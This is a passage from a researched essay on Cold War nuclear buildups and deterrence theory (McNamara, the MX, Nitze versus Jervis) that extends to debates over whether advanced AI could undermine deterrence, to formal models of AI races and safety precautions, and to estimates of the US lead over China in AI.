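While Gilpatric was preparing to announce that the United States was ahead, McNamara was planning to buy more missiles. The table compares the American plans with the latest forecasts of the Soviet force.

| Date of plan | Minuteman missiles | Polaris submarines | Forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1961 | 540 by mid-1964 | 19 | 200 to 700 in mid-1963 |
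| September 1961 | 600 by mid-1964, 1,000 by mid-1967 | 41 | 75 to 125 in mid-1963 |
| Autumn 1963 | 1,200 by mid-1969 | 41 | 400 to 700 in mid-1969 |

During 1961 the forecasts for mid-1963 fell steeply and the American goals rose. McNamara's draft put the existing Soviet force at 25 to 50 launchers, although the agencies had just lowered their estimate to 10 to 25. But he had made the same request for 100 Minuteman missiles in the next budget in a version he circulated to the armed services in August, and he did not reduce it when the estimate fell.

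The table also shows that Kennedy changed the plan for mid-1964 by only 60 Minuteman missiles. Most of his increase was scheduled for between 1964 and 1967. Eisenhower had set no goal for those years and might have added missiles too.

The Air Force was pressing McNamara for 2,600 Minuteman missiles by mid-1967. He told Kennedy that the services' proposals would cost $10 billion more than his own over five years and add very little. His calculations support this for cities. On middling assumptions, either force would destroy about 79 percent of Soviet urban industry after a Soviet surprise attack in 1967. The difference was much larger for military targets. On the most pessimistic assumptions, the services' force would destroy 97 percent of the unprotected Soviet ICBM sites and McNamara's only 43 percent. McNamara had also rejected "minimum deterrence", a force that could retaliate only against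 cities. General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, complained that McNamara's plan largely contradicted this position (LeMay 1961, *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18*). His objection had merit, but meeting it would have required an enormous force.

Kennedy's own advisers, by contrast, objected that the plan was too large. His military adviser, General Maxwell Taylor, summarised their views in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*. Most thought the proposed forces exceeded anything "that can be justified on purely military grounds", especially in light of the newer intelligence. They asked, for example, why the country needed 41 Polaris submarines threatening 200 Soviet cities when the 29 already committed could threaten about 150. Taylor also warned that even McNamara's plan might look small to the public, because many Americans believed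 that security required ever more missiles. The administration would have to persuade them otherwise.

The Australian scholar Desmond Ball used this kind of evidence in *Politics and Force Levels* (University of California Press, 1980) to argue that the number of Minuteman missiles was a political compromise. The Air Force wanted thousands, some White House advisers would have accepted a few hundred, and McNamara needed a figure that the services and Congress would tolerate. By the time he chose one, he and Kennedy knew that the gap did not exist. The journalist David Halberstam gave a similar account, in which McNamara admitted to Kennedy that a much smaller force would do but said that 950 was the fewest he could propose to Congress without disaster. Halberstam's account is second-hand and dates from 1972, so it is less reliable than the memoranda.

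Carl Kaysen, a White House aide who had tried to cut the missile programme in 1961, provided better support in October 1963. In a note that the State Department has published, he compared McNamara's last three annual plans:

- In 1961 McNamara justified the missiles as a way to attack Soviet forces in a controlled manner.
- In 1962 he put more weight on limiting damage to the United States.
- In 1963 he relied mainly on "assured destruction", the ability to devastate Soviet society after absorbing a surprise attack.

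The planned total of land- and sea-based missiles stayed at around 2,000 while the number of urgent Soviet targets fell from 1,225 to 750. Kaysen suspected that if he pressed the point, the Pentagon would "change the rationale of the DOD figures without changing the figures". He suggested that the figures might be the lowest the services would accept. A footnote to McNamara's 1961 table strengthens the suspicion. It projects 1,100 Minuteman missiles in silos by mid-1969, and the 100 mobile missiles McNamara then planned bring the total to 1,200, the same number he was defending two years later.

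Kaysen also examined what the last 250 missiles would achieve. Raising the force from 950 to 1,200 would increase the expected share of the Soviet population killed from 68 to 71 percent, at a cost of about $1 billion over five years. The gain was slightly larger if six separate factors all went badly, but Kaysen calculated that this would happen only once in 64 times, even if each bad outcome were as likely as the expected one. He still decided not to oppose them, because the immediate saving was small and he did not want to give an issue to supporters of Barry Goldwater, a hawkish Republican senator preparing to run for president.

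The force stopped at 1,000. A later budget memorandum in the National Security Archive lists the remaining 200 as a disputed item that would cost $1.3 billion over five years.

### Uncertainty and lead times

In a speech in San Francisco in September 1967, McNamara admitted that the United States had more warheads than it had planned and more than it needed. He said it would not have built so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans in 1961. He did not call the decision a mistake. The Soviet Union had few missiles in 1961 but could have built many, and he had felt obliged to insure against that.

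His budget review of February 1961 had already called for "an insurance philosophy", which meant paying for factories and development projects that the country might never need. At a JFK Library event, the historian Timothy Naftali pointed out that a president would have found it hard to say that Khrushchev was bluffing. Khrushchev was threatening Berlin, and before the satellites the intelligence agencies could not supply a firm count of Soviet missiles. In remarks quoted at the same event, Kennedy said that if the country had to make a mistake, he wanted it "to err on the side of security".

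The argument is strong for the spring of 1961. The extra factory capacity was cheap, and a Polaris submarine was useful whatever the Soviet Union built, because it could survive an attack. The argument is weaker for the autumn, when McNamara could have waited if his own assessment was right. He wrote then that new Minuteman missiles would take about 26 months from order to deployment, that factories would soon be able to make more than 60 a month, and that he was confident of detecting a larger Soviet buildup in time to respond. Satellites could by then photograph Soviet sites during the 18 months or more that it took to build them.

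McNamara kept some freedom to stop by ordering missiles year by year instead of committing himself to the whole planned force at once. In October 1962 the Air Force secretary still gave the goal as 800 missiles in a letter to Kennedy (Zuckert (1962)), and a year later McNamara proposed to buy only 50 of the next 250. His behavior is consistent with a belief in missiles as insurance, but also with bargaining with the Air Force a little at a time.

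The later Soviet buildup makes the American one look like better insurance than McNamara suggested in 1967. By 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,500 ICBM launchers, about 50 percent more than the United States. But nobody in 1961 had evidence of such a programme, so the outcome cannot show that the reasoning was sound. Besides his uncertainty, McNamara was concerned about people in his own department. On the White House recording in which Kennedy joked about having spread the missile gap myth, McNamara blamed the myth on "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon" and said he would not give such people grounds for creating another.

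### Carter, the MX and the fight over SALT II

The weapons of the second buildup were also in development before the scare. The Air Force began work on the B-1 bomber in 1970 and on the MX soon afterwards, and the Navy was designing the Trident submarine by 1972. The MX would carry ten warheads and be accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos, so the Air Force had a reason to want it even if its own silos were safe. Congress raised the question of vulnerability in 1976, when it refused to pay for putting the missile in fixed silos.

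American war plans were another reason to build the MX. GAO's *Countervailing Strategy Demands Revision Of Strategic Force Acquisition Plans* (1981) describes a policy that the Pentagon announced in 1979 and Carter confirmed in July 1980. The policy required the United States to be able to fight limited nuclear wars and attack well-protected military targets. GAO found that no existing American weapon could both reach such targets quickly and destroy them reliably. The MX could do both, so the policy would have created a demand for it even if nobody had worried about a Soviet first strike.

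In 1979 Carter approved a plan to move 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah, 23 for each missile. The official cost estimate was about $33 billion. To aim two warheads at every shelter, an attacker would need 9,200, more than the Soviet Union had on all its ICBMs.

Politics influenced the timing considerably. Carter approved the missile in June, eleven days before he signed the SALT II treaty, and he needed the votes of senators who thought he was neglecting American defences. Paul Nitze's Committee on the Present Danger was leading the campaign against the treaty. Its members argued in testimony and pamphlets that SALT II would leave the Soviet Union with 308 very large SS-18 missiles while the United States had nothing comparable. They made the treaty harder to approve and probably increased the number of new weapons needed to win approval. They did not defeat it on their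 own; Carter asked the Senate to postpone the vote in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

The committee's position was awkward because anyone who feared for the silos had a strong reason to keep SALT II. The shelters could protect the MX only if the Soviet Union did not add warheads, and the treaty prevented it from doing so. The 38-warhead SS-18 that Soviet officials had considered would have supplied enough warheads to cover every shelter twice. That missile may never have been practical, but American planners could not have counted on that.

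### Reagan and the Scowcroft Commission

Reagan had joined the Committee on the Present Danger before he became president, and he gave posts to more than thirty of its members. His programme of October 1981 would cost about $180 billion over six years. It included 100 MX missiles, 100 B-1 bombers, a more accurate missile for the Trident submarines and better communications with the nuclear forces.

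Reagan rejected the MX shelters, which faced fierce opposition in Nevada and Utah from ranchers, the Mormon church and some of his own political allies. He also halved the number of MX missiles while his officials were describing the Soviet threat as growing. If he had been responding to that threat, he should have increased the number. In 1982 he proposed "dense pack", which placed silos so close together that the first Soviet warheads to explode would destroy the warheads arriving behind them. Congress refused to pay for it, and he turned to the Scowcroft Commission.

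The commission defended its plan to put 100 MX missiles in Minuteman silos partly with an argument about timing. Soviet submarines near the American coast could hit the bomber bases within about 15 minutes, but their missiles were too inaccurate to destroy silos. Soviet ICBMs could destroy the silos but needed about 30 minutes. If the Soviet Union launched both at once, the submarine missiles would hit the bases well before the ICBMs arrived, and the president could fire the Minuteman missiles with no doubt that an attack was under way. If it timed them to land together, radars and satellites would detect the ICBMs early enough for the bombers to escape. On this argument, the force as a whole was not vulnerable even though the silos were. The commission also wanted the MX as a sign of national resolve and as something to trade in arms negotiations.

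This was good reasoning about deterrence, but it removed the original justification for a new way of basing the missile. The table gives the number of Soviet warheads needed to destroy the missiles under each plan, assuming two warheads for each shelter or silo. The figures for the mobile missiles come from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, as reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Strategic Forces at the Brink of START* (1988).

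| Plan | American warheads at risk | Soviet warheads needed | Soviet warheads per American warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 MX among 4,600 shelters | 2,000 | 9,200 | 4.6 |
| 100 MX in silos | 1,000 | 200 | 0.2 |
| 50 MX on trains across the rail network | 500 | 10,000 | 20 |
| 500 small mobile missiles, after dispersal | 500 | 9,500 | 19 |

An MX carried more warheads than a Minuteman, which had at most three, so putting an MX in a Minuteman silo made the silo a more tempting target. Congress eventually allowed only 50 MX missiles in silos and withheld the other 50 until the administration found a safer place for them. The Air Force then proposed putting MX missiles on trains. But in peacetime the trains would have stood at no more than seven bases, and a surprise attack on those bases might have destroyed nearly all the trains. The figure of 10,000 applies only if the president had sent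 the trains out in time.

The commission's small single-warhead missile was a more serious answer to the vulnerability of the silos, but the Air Force estimated that 500 of them would cost $40 billion over fifteen years, about three times as much as the same number of warheads on mobile MX missiles. President George H. W. Bush cancelled the trains in 1991 and the small missile in 1992, as the Cold War ended. The United States had deployed 50 MX missiles, all in silos.

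### How much the scares account for

The missile gap hastened the first buildup more than it caused it. Without Sputnik, Eisenhower would still have had Atlas, Titan and Polaris, and probably some version of Minuteman. The scare brought more money in 1958 and better protection for the bombers. It probably also helped raise Eisenhower's goal from the 80 ICBMs planned in 1957 to about 800, but nobody can say by how much, because Minuteman also made each additional missile much cheaper.

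For Kennedy, the records allow a rougher but more useful division, based on when he committed himself to the weapons. He planned 460 more Minuteman missiles and 22 more Polaris submarines than Eisenhower's last goals. By November 1961 he had committed himself to 60 of those missiles and 10 of the submarines, mostly while estimates of the Soviet force were still high, so fear of that force may well have caused these decisions. The other 400 missiles and 12 submarines, which would cost roughly $4 billion at McNamara's prices, were still only proposals when the estimates collapsed, so belief in the gap cannot explain why he went ahead with them. The expectations that belief had created among voters, in Congress and in the Air Force explain a good part of it, and real uncertainty about the late 1960s explains some of the rest.

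Much less of the second buildup can be traced to fear for the silos. That fear produced the shelter plan and the small missile, and the United States deployed neither. It gave Reagan a public argument for the B-1, the MX and the new Trident missile, but the services had wanted such weapons for years, and the policy of attacking protected Soviet targets gave them a separate reason to want them. The evidence is also weaker, because the case about Carter and Reagan rests mainly on dates, public statements and what they finally built, whereas McNamara and Kaysen explained their numbers in secret papers that historians can now read. The fear may have made Congress more willing to fund the whole $180 billion programme, but so did the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and these records do not show how much each contributed.

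## Theory: whether a lead matters when both sides can retaliate

Suppose that, as feared, the Soviet Union had several hundred ICBMs in 1961 and could destroy nine in ten American silos in 1981. The United States would have been in danger only if Soviet leaders could have used that advantage by starting a war or threatening one. Even strategists who agreed about the strength of Soviet missile forces disagreed about whether Soviet leaders could do this.

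### Nitze's argument

In the early 1970s Henry Kissinger asked what strategic superiority was and what anyone could do with it. Nitze replied in *The Strategic Balance Between Hope and Skepticism* by asking how much inferiority the United States should accept if superiority meant nothing. He also thought that people who spoke of "overkill" were counting every weapon in the arsenal, when only those that survived an attack, worked and got through enemy defences would matter.

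He developed his answer in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1976. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, describes the chain of events he feared:

1. Soviet missiles destroy the American ICBMs in their silos but kill relatively few civilians.
2. The president can retaliate only against Soviet cities, whose people have already left or taken shelter.
3. If he attacks those cities, the Soviet Union destroys American cities with the missiles it held back.
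4. He therefore surrenders, which saves about 100 million American lives.
5. Both governments can foresee this outcome, so Soviet leaders take more risks in every dispute and the United States gives way without a war.

Nitze worried most about the last step, the surrender. It was very unlikely, but he thought that its being plausible would be enough to embolden Moscow. The Soviet Union had backed down over Cuba in 1962, and he expected that the United States would have to back down in the next such crisis.

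Much of the argument depended on Soviet civil defence. In July 1976 Nitze told Jimmy Carter, then a presidential candidate, that by the mid-1980s American forces retaliating after a Soviet first strike would kill only 4.5 percent of the Soviet population. Cyrus Vance and Harold Brown, who later became Carter's secretaries of state and defense, objected that this was a worst case built on doubtful assumptions about Soviet shelters and American targeting. Even if the figure was right, it meant about 12 million deaths. Nitze's scenario requires Soviet leaders to accept that loss, or to be almost certain that the president would not inflict it.

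### Jervis's reply

The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* (1979), argued that mutual vulnerability had transformed strategy. A state with military superiority could expect victory until both sides had a second-strike capability. After that, it could expect victory only if its superiority was great enough to take that capability away from the enemy. Scholars call this change the nuclear revolution.

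In reply, Jervis mainly denies that the president would be the one to yield. Nitze pictured an American leader giving up because he could not bear to lose his cities. But a Soviet leader who had just destroyed the silos would also risk losing his, because American submarines could still reach them. His remaining missiles could not stop the ones the submarines fired. He would have to risk his country on the chance that the president would back down, and more warheads would not improve the odds much. If both leaders are equally vulnerable, the outcome depends on which of them cares more about the dispute.

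A few years later, Jervis's *Deterrence and Perception* also questioned the earlier steps. Jervis shared other experts' doubts about the silo calculation, and doubted that a country losing an exchange of attacks on missile silos would keep sparing the other side's cities. He wrote that no leader had ever accepted uncertainties as great as those of a first strike. He saw a similar flaw in the American remedy. Brown wanted the United States to be able to attack the Soviet army, security forces and Communist Party, on the theory that Soviet leaders valued these as much as their people. Jervis pointed out that the Soviet Union would then have the same reason to retaliate against American cities, so the new threat would be no more credible than the old one.

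This reply works better against the window of vulnerability than against the missile gap, because it assumes that both sides can retaliate. In the late 1950s, several hundred Soviet ICBMs might have destroyed most of the exposed American bombers. Nitze himself thought the balance had become much more stable since then. Even a real missile gap would have been most dangerous for only a year or two, because by 1961 Polaris was in service and more bombers were on alert.

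Jervis added that the alarm itself could do harm through what he called self-deterrence. In the 1930s, fear that Germany would destroy London from the air at the start of a war made British leaders reluctant to confront Hitler. They overestimated the damage from each ton of bombs by a factor of 25, and the German air force had no plans for such a campaign. Americans who believed in Soviet superiority might become similarly timid and give Moscow an advantage that its missiles did not provide. Nitze could have accepted much of this, since he also thought that perceptions mattered, but he wanted to correct them by building weapons, while Jervis wanted Americans to stop trusting the calculations.

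### The case that superiority gives leverage

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig starts from the same premise as Jervis, that neither side wants a nuclear war, but reaches the opposite conclusion. In his account, a leader can't credibly threaten to start a suicidal war on purpose, but can let a crisis grow more dangerous and wait for the other side to lose its nerve. This tactic is known as brinkmanship, and the side that can tolerate more risk wins.

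A simple calculation shows how superiority might help. Let V be the value of winning the dispute and D the damage from a nuclear war, both compared with backing down. If p is the chance that standing firm leads to war, it is worth standing firm as long as

p < V / (V + D).

If V, the value of what is at stake, is 1 and D, the damage from war, is 99, a leader will accept a 1 percent chance of war. If superior forces could destroy enough enemy missiles to reduce D to 49, he would accept 2 percent and could outlast an opponent who would accept only 1 percent. Jervis holds that two countries able to destroy each other's cities face nearly the same D, so the outcome depends on V. Kroenig holds that leaders notice the difference between a terrible war and a worse one. The formula cannot settle the disagreement, because the answer depends on how leaders think about tens of millions of deaths.

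Keir Lieber and Daryl Press doubt that the ability to retaliate is permanent. In 2006 they simulated an American surprise attack on Russia and concluded that it would have a good chance of destroying all of Russia's long-range nuclear weapons. In 2017 they estimated that the chance of a single American warhead destroying a silo hardened to 3,000 psi had risen since 1985 from 54 to 74 percent for a land-based missile and from 9 to 80 percent for a submarine-launched one. They also argued that better sensors were making submarines and mobile missiles easier to find. Green and Long's finding that Soviet leaders doubted their own ability to retaliate suggests that governments take the possibility of losing that ability seriously.

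Lieber and Press's results come from the same kind of calculation as the estimates of Minuteman vulnerability, and nobody can test them either. The attacker also needs near-perfect success. If a strike had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 mobile launchers, it would destroy all of them only 37 percent of the time. One surviving missile with several warheads could kill millions of people. Lieber and Press do show that states have to keep working to protect their ability to retaliate, which helps explain why the superpowers went on competing after both had it.

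### Two statistical tests

Two studies in the same 2013 issue of *International Organization* seem to contradict each other. Kroenig found that nuclear superiority helps countries win crises, while Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that nuclear weapons do not help countries extract concessions.

| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 52 observations from 20 crises between nuclear-armed countries | More than 200 demands backed by a threat of force, 1918 to 2001 |
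| Comparison | The side with more nuclear weapons against the side with fewer | Countries with nuclear weapons against countries without them |
| Success rate | 54 percent against 15 percent | About 20 percent against 32 percent |

Kroenig divided each crisis into pairs of opponents and counted every pair twice, once from each side. The superior side still had an advantage after he allowed for conventional military strength and for the possibility that only certain disputes become nuclear crises. Sechser and Fuhrmann made similar adjustments. They concluded that nuclear states were no more likely than others to succeed, but did not conclude that the weapons made success less likely. They attributed the lack of advantage to two things: nuclear weapons are of little use for seizing what a country wants, and the consequences of using them over a limited demand would be far too severe for the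 user.

The two studies reach different results partly because they address different questions. Kroenig looked only at cases where both sides had nuclear weapons and asked whether having more of them helped. Many of Sechser and Fuhrmann's cases involve a target with no nuclear weapons. They also counted only demands that the other side change its behaviour, whereas a country in Kroenig's data could win by defending what it already had. Both results could be right if nuclear weapons help a country defend what it has but don't help it extort concessions.

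Kroenig's evidence is also thinner than 52 observations suggest. His percentages correspond to 14 wins for the superior side and 4 for the inferior one. If no pair had two winners, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 3 percent of the time. But several pairs belong to the same crisis, and the superior side in many pairs was the United States, which had other advantages. Coding outcomes also takes judgement. Kroenig treats the Cuban missile crisis as an American victory, but Jervis wrote in the late 1980s that the more historians learned about it, the more it looked like a compromise. Sechser and Fuhrmann's data would miss any cases in which a target that feared nuclear weapons might have given in before anyone made an open threat.

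The missile gap provides a rough test of Nitze's last step. From November 1958 Khrushchev demanded that Western troops leave West Berlin, but they stayed, even though many Americans believed the Soviet Union was moving ahead in missiles. This counts against the idea that a country will yield just because it believes itself inferior, though not decisively, since Eisenhower doubted the gap and had many more bombers. Nitze thought the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 proved him right, but the United States had never promised to defend Afghanistan, so Moscow had little reason to expect a nuclear confrontation there.

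### Whether states strike before a window closes

The word "window" implies a deadline. In *Causes of War* (1999), Stephen Van Evera argued that war becomes more likely when a country expects its relative power to fall, because it then has a reason to fight now. The country may have a fading chance to attack, which he called a window of opportunity, or a growing weakness that others could exploit, which he called a window of vulnerability.

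In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon explained why bargaining might fail to prevent such a war. Imagine that the two sides are dividing something worth 100 and each would lose 10 by fighting. The declining country would have a 70 percent chance of winning a war today, so fighting is worth 70 − 10 = 60 to it. Later its chance would be only 40 percent, and it would have to accept a settlement worth between 30 and 50. Both sides would prefer a permanent agreement that gave it 65 to a war. But the rising country cannot commit to keeping that agreement once it is stronger, so the declining country fights.

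If each side would lose 100 in a war instead of 10, fighting today is worth −30, which is worse than any later settlement. A real ability to retaliate therefore removes most of the temptation to fight now. The danger returns when a country thinks it can disarm its opponent or expects to lose its own ability to retaliate.

Van Evera's theory also suggests a risk in the American response to the window of vulnerability. If the Soviet Union had a temporary advantage, its leaders could learn from each announcement of new American missiles when that advantage would end. American officials had considered this risk. Nitze recalled that Elliot Richardson, defense secretary in 1973, was impressed by the political scientist Samuel Huntington's argument that the risk of war would be greatest if the Soviet Union gained clear superiority and the United States then set out to catch up.

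In 1984 Richard Ned Lebow asked in the journal *International Security* whether states take advantage of such windows. He pointed out that Germany had an excellent opportunity to attack in 1905, when Russia had lost a war to Japan and was facing a revolution at home, but did not take it. Germany went to war in 1914, when Russia had largely recovered and Germany's prospects were worse, so military advantage alone did not explain the timing. The United States also passed up a larger opportunity between 1945 and 1949, when only it had nuclear weapons.

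Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor supports Van Evera. Jervis explains that Japanese leaders in 1941 expected their position to erode drastically if they stayed at peace. Germany in 1914 partly fits too, since some of its generals wanted to fight before Russia grew stronger. Windows seem to matter most to leaders who already consider war likely and see no tolerable alternative. Soviet leaders around 1980 had no comparable reason for despair, and no country has started a major war against a nuclear-armed rival to stop its own decline.

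### Johnson's periods of peril

In the spring of 1983, during the debate over the MX missile, Robert H. Johnson published an article in *Foreign Affairs* on why Americans kept predicting "periods of peril", comparing three forecasts. NSC-68, a secret government paper from 1950, treated 1954 as the year when the Soviet Union would have enough atomic bombs for a devastating surprise attack. The Gaither Report put the critical period in 1959 or early 1960, and believers in the window of vulnerability put it in the first half of the 1980s. All three periods passed without a Soviet attack.

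Johnson thought uncertainty about Soviet intentions explained much of the pattern. Nobody could measure what Soviet leaders wanted, so analysts concentrated on weapons, which they could try to count. They assumed that Moscow would exploit any advantage the count seemed to show. The forecasts also tended to follow shocks, such as the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, the launch of Sputnik in 1957, and, in the 1970s, Soviet nuclear parity and the American defeat in Vietnam.

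Jervis's account of Britain in the 1930s suggests that such forecasts also last because nobody in that debate gained by proving the estimates wrong. The Royal Air Force wanted to believe in bombing because this justified its independence. People who favoured appeasing Hitler used the high estimates to argue that war would be too destructive, and their opponents used them to argue that Britain must rearm.

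Johnson's three cases are not independent, because Nitze was prominent in both missile scares and was also NSC-68's main author. They may be better evidence about a small group of strategists than about Americans in general. A warning can also prevent the disaster it predicts. This defence of the warnings is plausible for the bomber alerts of the late 1950s but weak for the 1980s, because the United States never deployed the mobile missiles that were supposed to close the window of vulnerability.

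### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive advanced AI

Some writers now fear that AI could give one country a way to escape retaliation, which neither superpower ever had. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage that a country might gain from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. With "subnuclear dominance", the country could defeat rivals, for example with a cyberweapon that destroys their infrastructure, but their nuclear deterrents would remain intact. With a "strategic monopoly", it could overcome those deterrents too. AI might make this possible by locating submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making missile defence work.

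They also make a version of the window argument, that a rival that saw such a breakthrough coming might attack the project before it was complete. As precedents, they cite Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and American discussions in the early 1960s about crippling the Chinese nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, so these cases also fit Lebow's view that states consider exploiting such windows more often than they do so.

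In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence would survive artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he uses for everything from present systems to superintelligence. Nuclear weapons were revolutionary, he writes, because they allow a country to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting risk.

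To undo this, AGI would have to make possible either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks both are unlikely:

- A first strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to succeed together, from sensors to missiles, and nobody could rehearse it.
- The defender could respond with decoys, hidden weapons and stricter separation of its command systems from outside networks. If the oceans became transparent, it could move missile submarines into large lakes.
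- A country facing a perfect missile shield could deliver bombs by other means, such as smuggling.
- Even a brilliant weapon design has to pass through factories, training and military organisations before it is of any use.

The disagreement is largely about time. Fearon assumes that a country can see a threat to its deterrent and counter it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all military innovation, so the lagging country might not have enough time. Fearon's point about factories and organisations answers the idea of a sudden leap well, because the leader faces those delays too. It is weaker against cyberattacks, which need few factories. He admits that some of the countermeasures would be dangerous, and smuggled bombs would surely make a crisis worse. He also accepts that AGI could help a country seize less vital territory, citing a Chinese attack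 on Taiwan as a case where better targeting might matter. This is close to the idea of subnuclear dominance.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) object in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a danger that is hard to conceive of is not necessarily improbable. They also point out that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis. This seriously qualifies Fearon's optimism, since Soviet officers prepared to launch early partly because they misread American silos. Fearon himself thinks nuclear war is more likely to result from mutual fear in a crisis than from a deliberate first strike.

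Whether a country would start a preventive war over AI is harder to judge. In the same Perry World House volume, Miles Brundage argues that the usual reassurances are weaker for AI, because the balance could change within weeks or months, while the superpowers had years to develop stable habits of deterrence. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's bargaining theory and finds a significant risk, mainly because a country about to gain superintelligence could not credibly promise to restrain itself later. Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful. They expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself.

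Hendrycks and colleagues hope that threats of sabotage will keep the peace. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, any country that tried to gain an AI monopoly would expect its rivals to disable its project by cyberattack or, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, replies that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. It adds that neither would know exactly when to attack, because intelligence about the other's progress would be unreliable and there is no obvious threshold for attacking.

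*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) draws an awkward implication from the case for racing to build superintelligence. If superintelligence cannot defeat a nuclear deterrent, the first country to build it does not gain a decisive military advantage. If it can, nuclear-armed rivals have strong reason to stop the project by force before it succeeds. This second possibility resembles the danger Huntington saw in an American attempt to catch up, but it depends on rivals noticing the project in time and believing what they see.

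### Formal models of technology races

Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers that both hold back and races only if it expects the other to race. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They choose the trust dilemma because they think even the winner would risk war, loss of control over its AI and the end of its own democracy. If they are right, each government mainly needs to know whether the other is holding back, and inspections could make both safer.

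Other models examine what happens when rivals learn how far ahead or behind they are. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. With two teams it works as follows:

- Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum.
- Each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its performance is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down.
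- The team with the higher performance wins and uses its AI. If its safety level is s, the chance of a disaster that ruins everyone is 1 − s.
- A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − η if its rival wins safely, and 0 after a disaster. The number η measures enmity. When η is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose each team knows the other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. The laggard will cut its safety until winning is worth no more than losing, which happens when its safety is (1 − η) times the leader's. The leader has to cut its own safety just enough to stay in front. The two conditions together give

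leader's safety = Δ / η,

or complete safety if Δ is at least η. With enmity of 0.9, a lead of 0.45 produces a 50 percent chance of disaster. A lead of 0.09 produces a 90 percent chance. A close race is the most dangerous kind.

The effect of information depends on how often races are close. The table gives the average chance of disaster under these assumptions, with enmity of 0.9.

| What each team knows | Capabilities between 0 and 1 | Capabilities between 0 and 3 |
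|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 44% | 0% |
| Its own capability only | 65% | 13% |
| Both capabilities | 63% | 27% |

Learning about the rival doubles the risk when capabilities vary widely. A highly capable team that knows only its own strength can assume it is probably ahead and take precautions, but it cuts those precautions if it learns that its rival is almost as good. Knowledge of the rival makes almost no difference when capabilities vary little, because most races are close anyway. Armstrong and his colleagues also found that more teams and more enmity could increase the danger.

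In their model the team with the higher performance always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, relax this assumption by adding luck. If one country's performance exceeds the other's by d, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−md)).

The number m, called decisiveness, measures how much a lead raises a country's chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, a country wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6, and 99 percent if m is 50.

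They find that knowing a rival's capability raises the risk only when decisiveness is high. In their plotted example, open information is safer than secrecy when decisiveness (m) is below 6 and riskier above it. When decisiveness is low, luck largely decides the race, so cutting precautions gains a country little, and two close rivals who know they are close both become more careful. With open information, countries far apart in capability can also see that competing has little point. But a country that doesn't know even its own capability is always at least as cautious as one that does, so not all knowledge makes the race safer.

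In an extension of the model, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Both countries then take fewer precautions, because each controls only part of the risk and gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions.

These results are hard to apply because nobody can measure decisiveness directly. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging it by how confident scientists are. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and researchers in several countries still published important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and the United States spent heavily on building one. That fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have encouraged speed and secrecy anyway.

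They use the missile gap as another example, arguing that the United States hurried its ICBM programme because it thought it was behind and might not have done so if it had known the truth. The speed-up after Sputnik supports this, but McNamara raised his missile goals in 1961 as the estimates of Soviet strength fell. In the model, each country either knows its rival's capability or makes an unbiased guess at it. This leaves out deliberate exaggeration like Khrushchev's, which mattered a great deal in the missile gap.

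## Measurements of the American lead over China in AI

The formal models of technology races represent each side's capability as a single number, but nobody has such a number for real AI. Estimates from researchers, officials and companies, using different tests, models and dates, put the best Chinese AI models anywhere from about two to ten months behind the best American ones.

Most researchers compare open-weight models, whose weights are published, with closed ones. This is a rough stand-in for comparing China with the United States, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American. The comparison leaves out closed Chinese models, which could be better than the open ones.

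### User votes

On the website Arena, a user types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns millions of votes into ratings. The Stanford AI Index 2026 puts the best American model 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in ratings of this kind, down from 17 percent in 2023.

The percentage is hard to interpret because the ratings have no natural zero. Top models score about 1,500, so 2.7 percent is roughly 40 points. On this scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, and a 40-point lead means users would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. If the site added 1,000 points to every rating, those odds would stay the same but the gap would fall to 1.6 percent.

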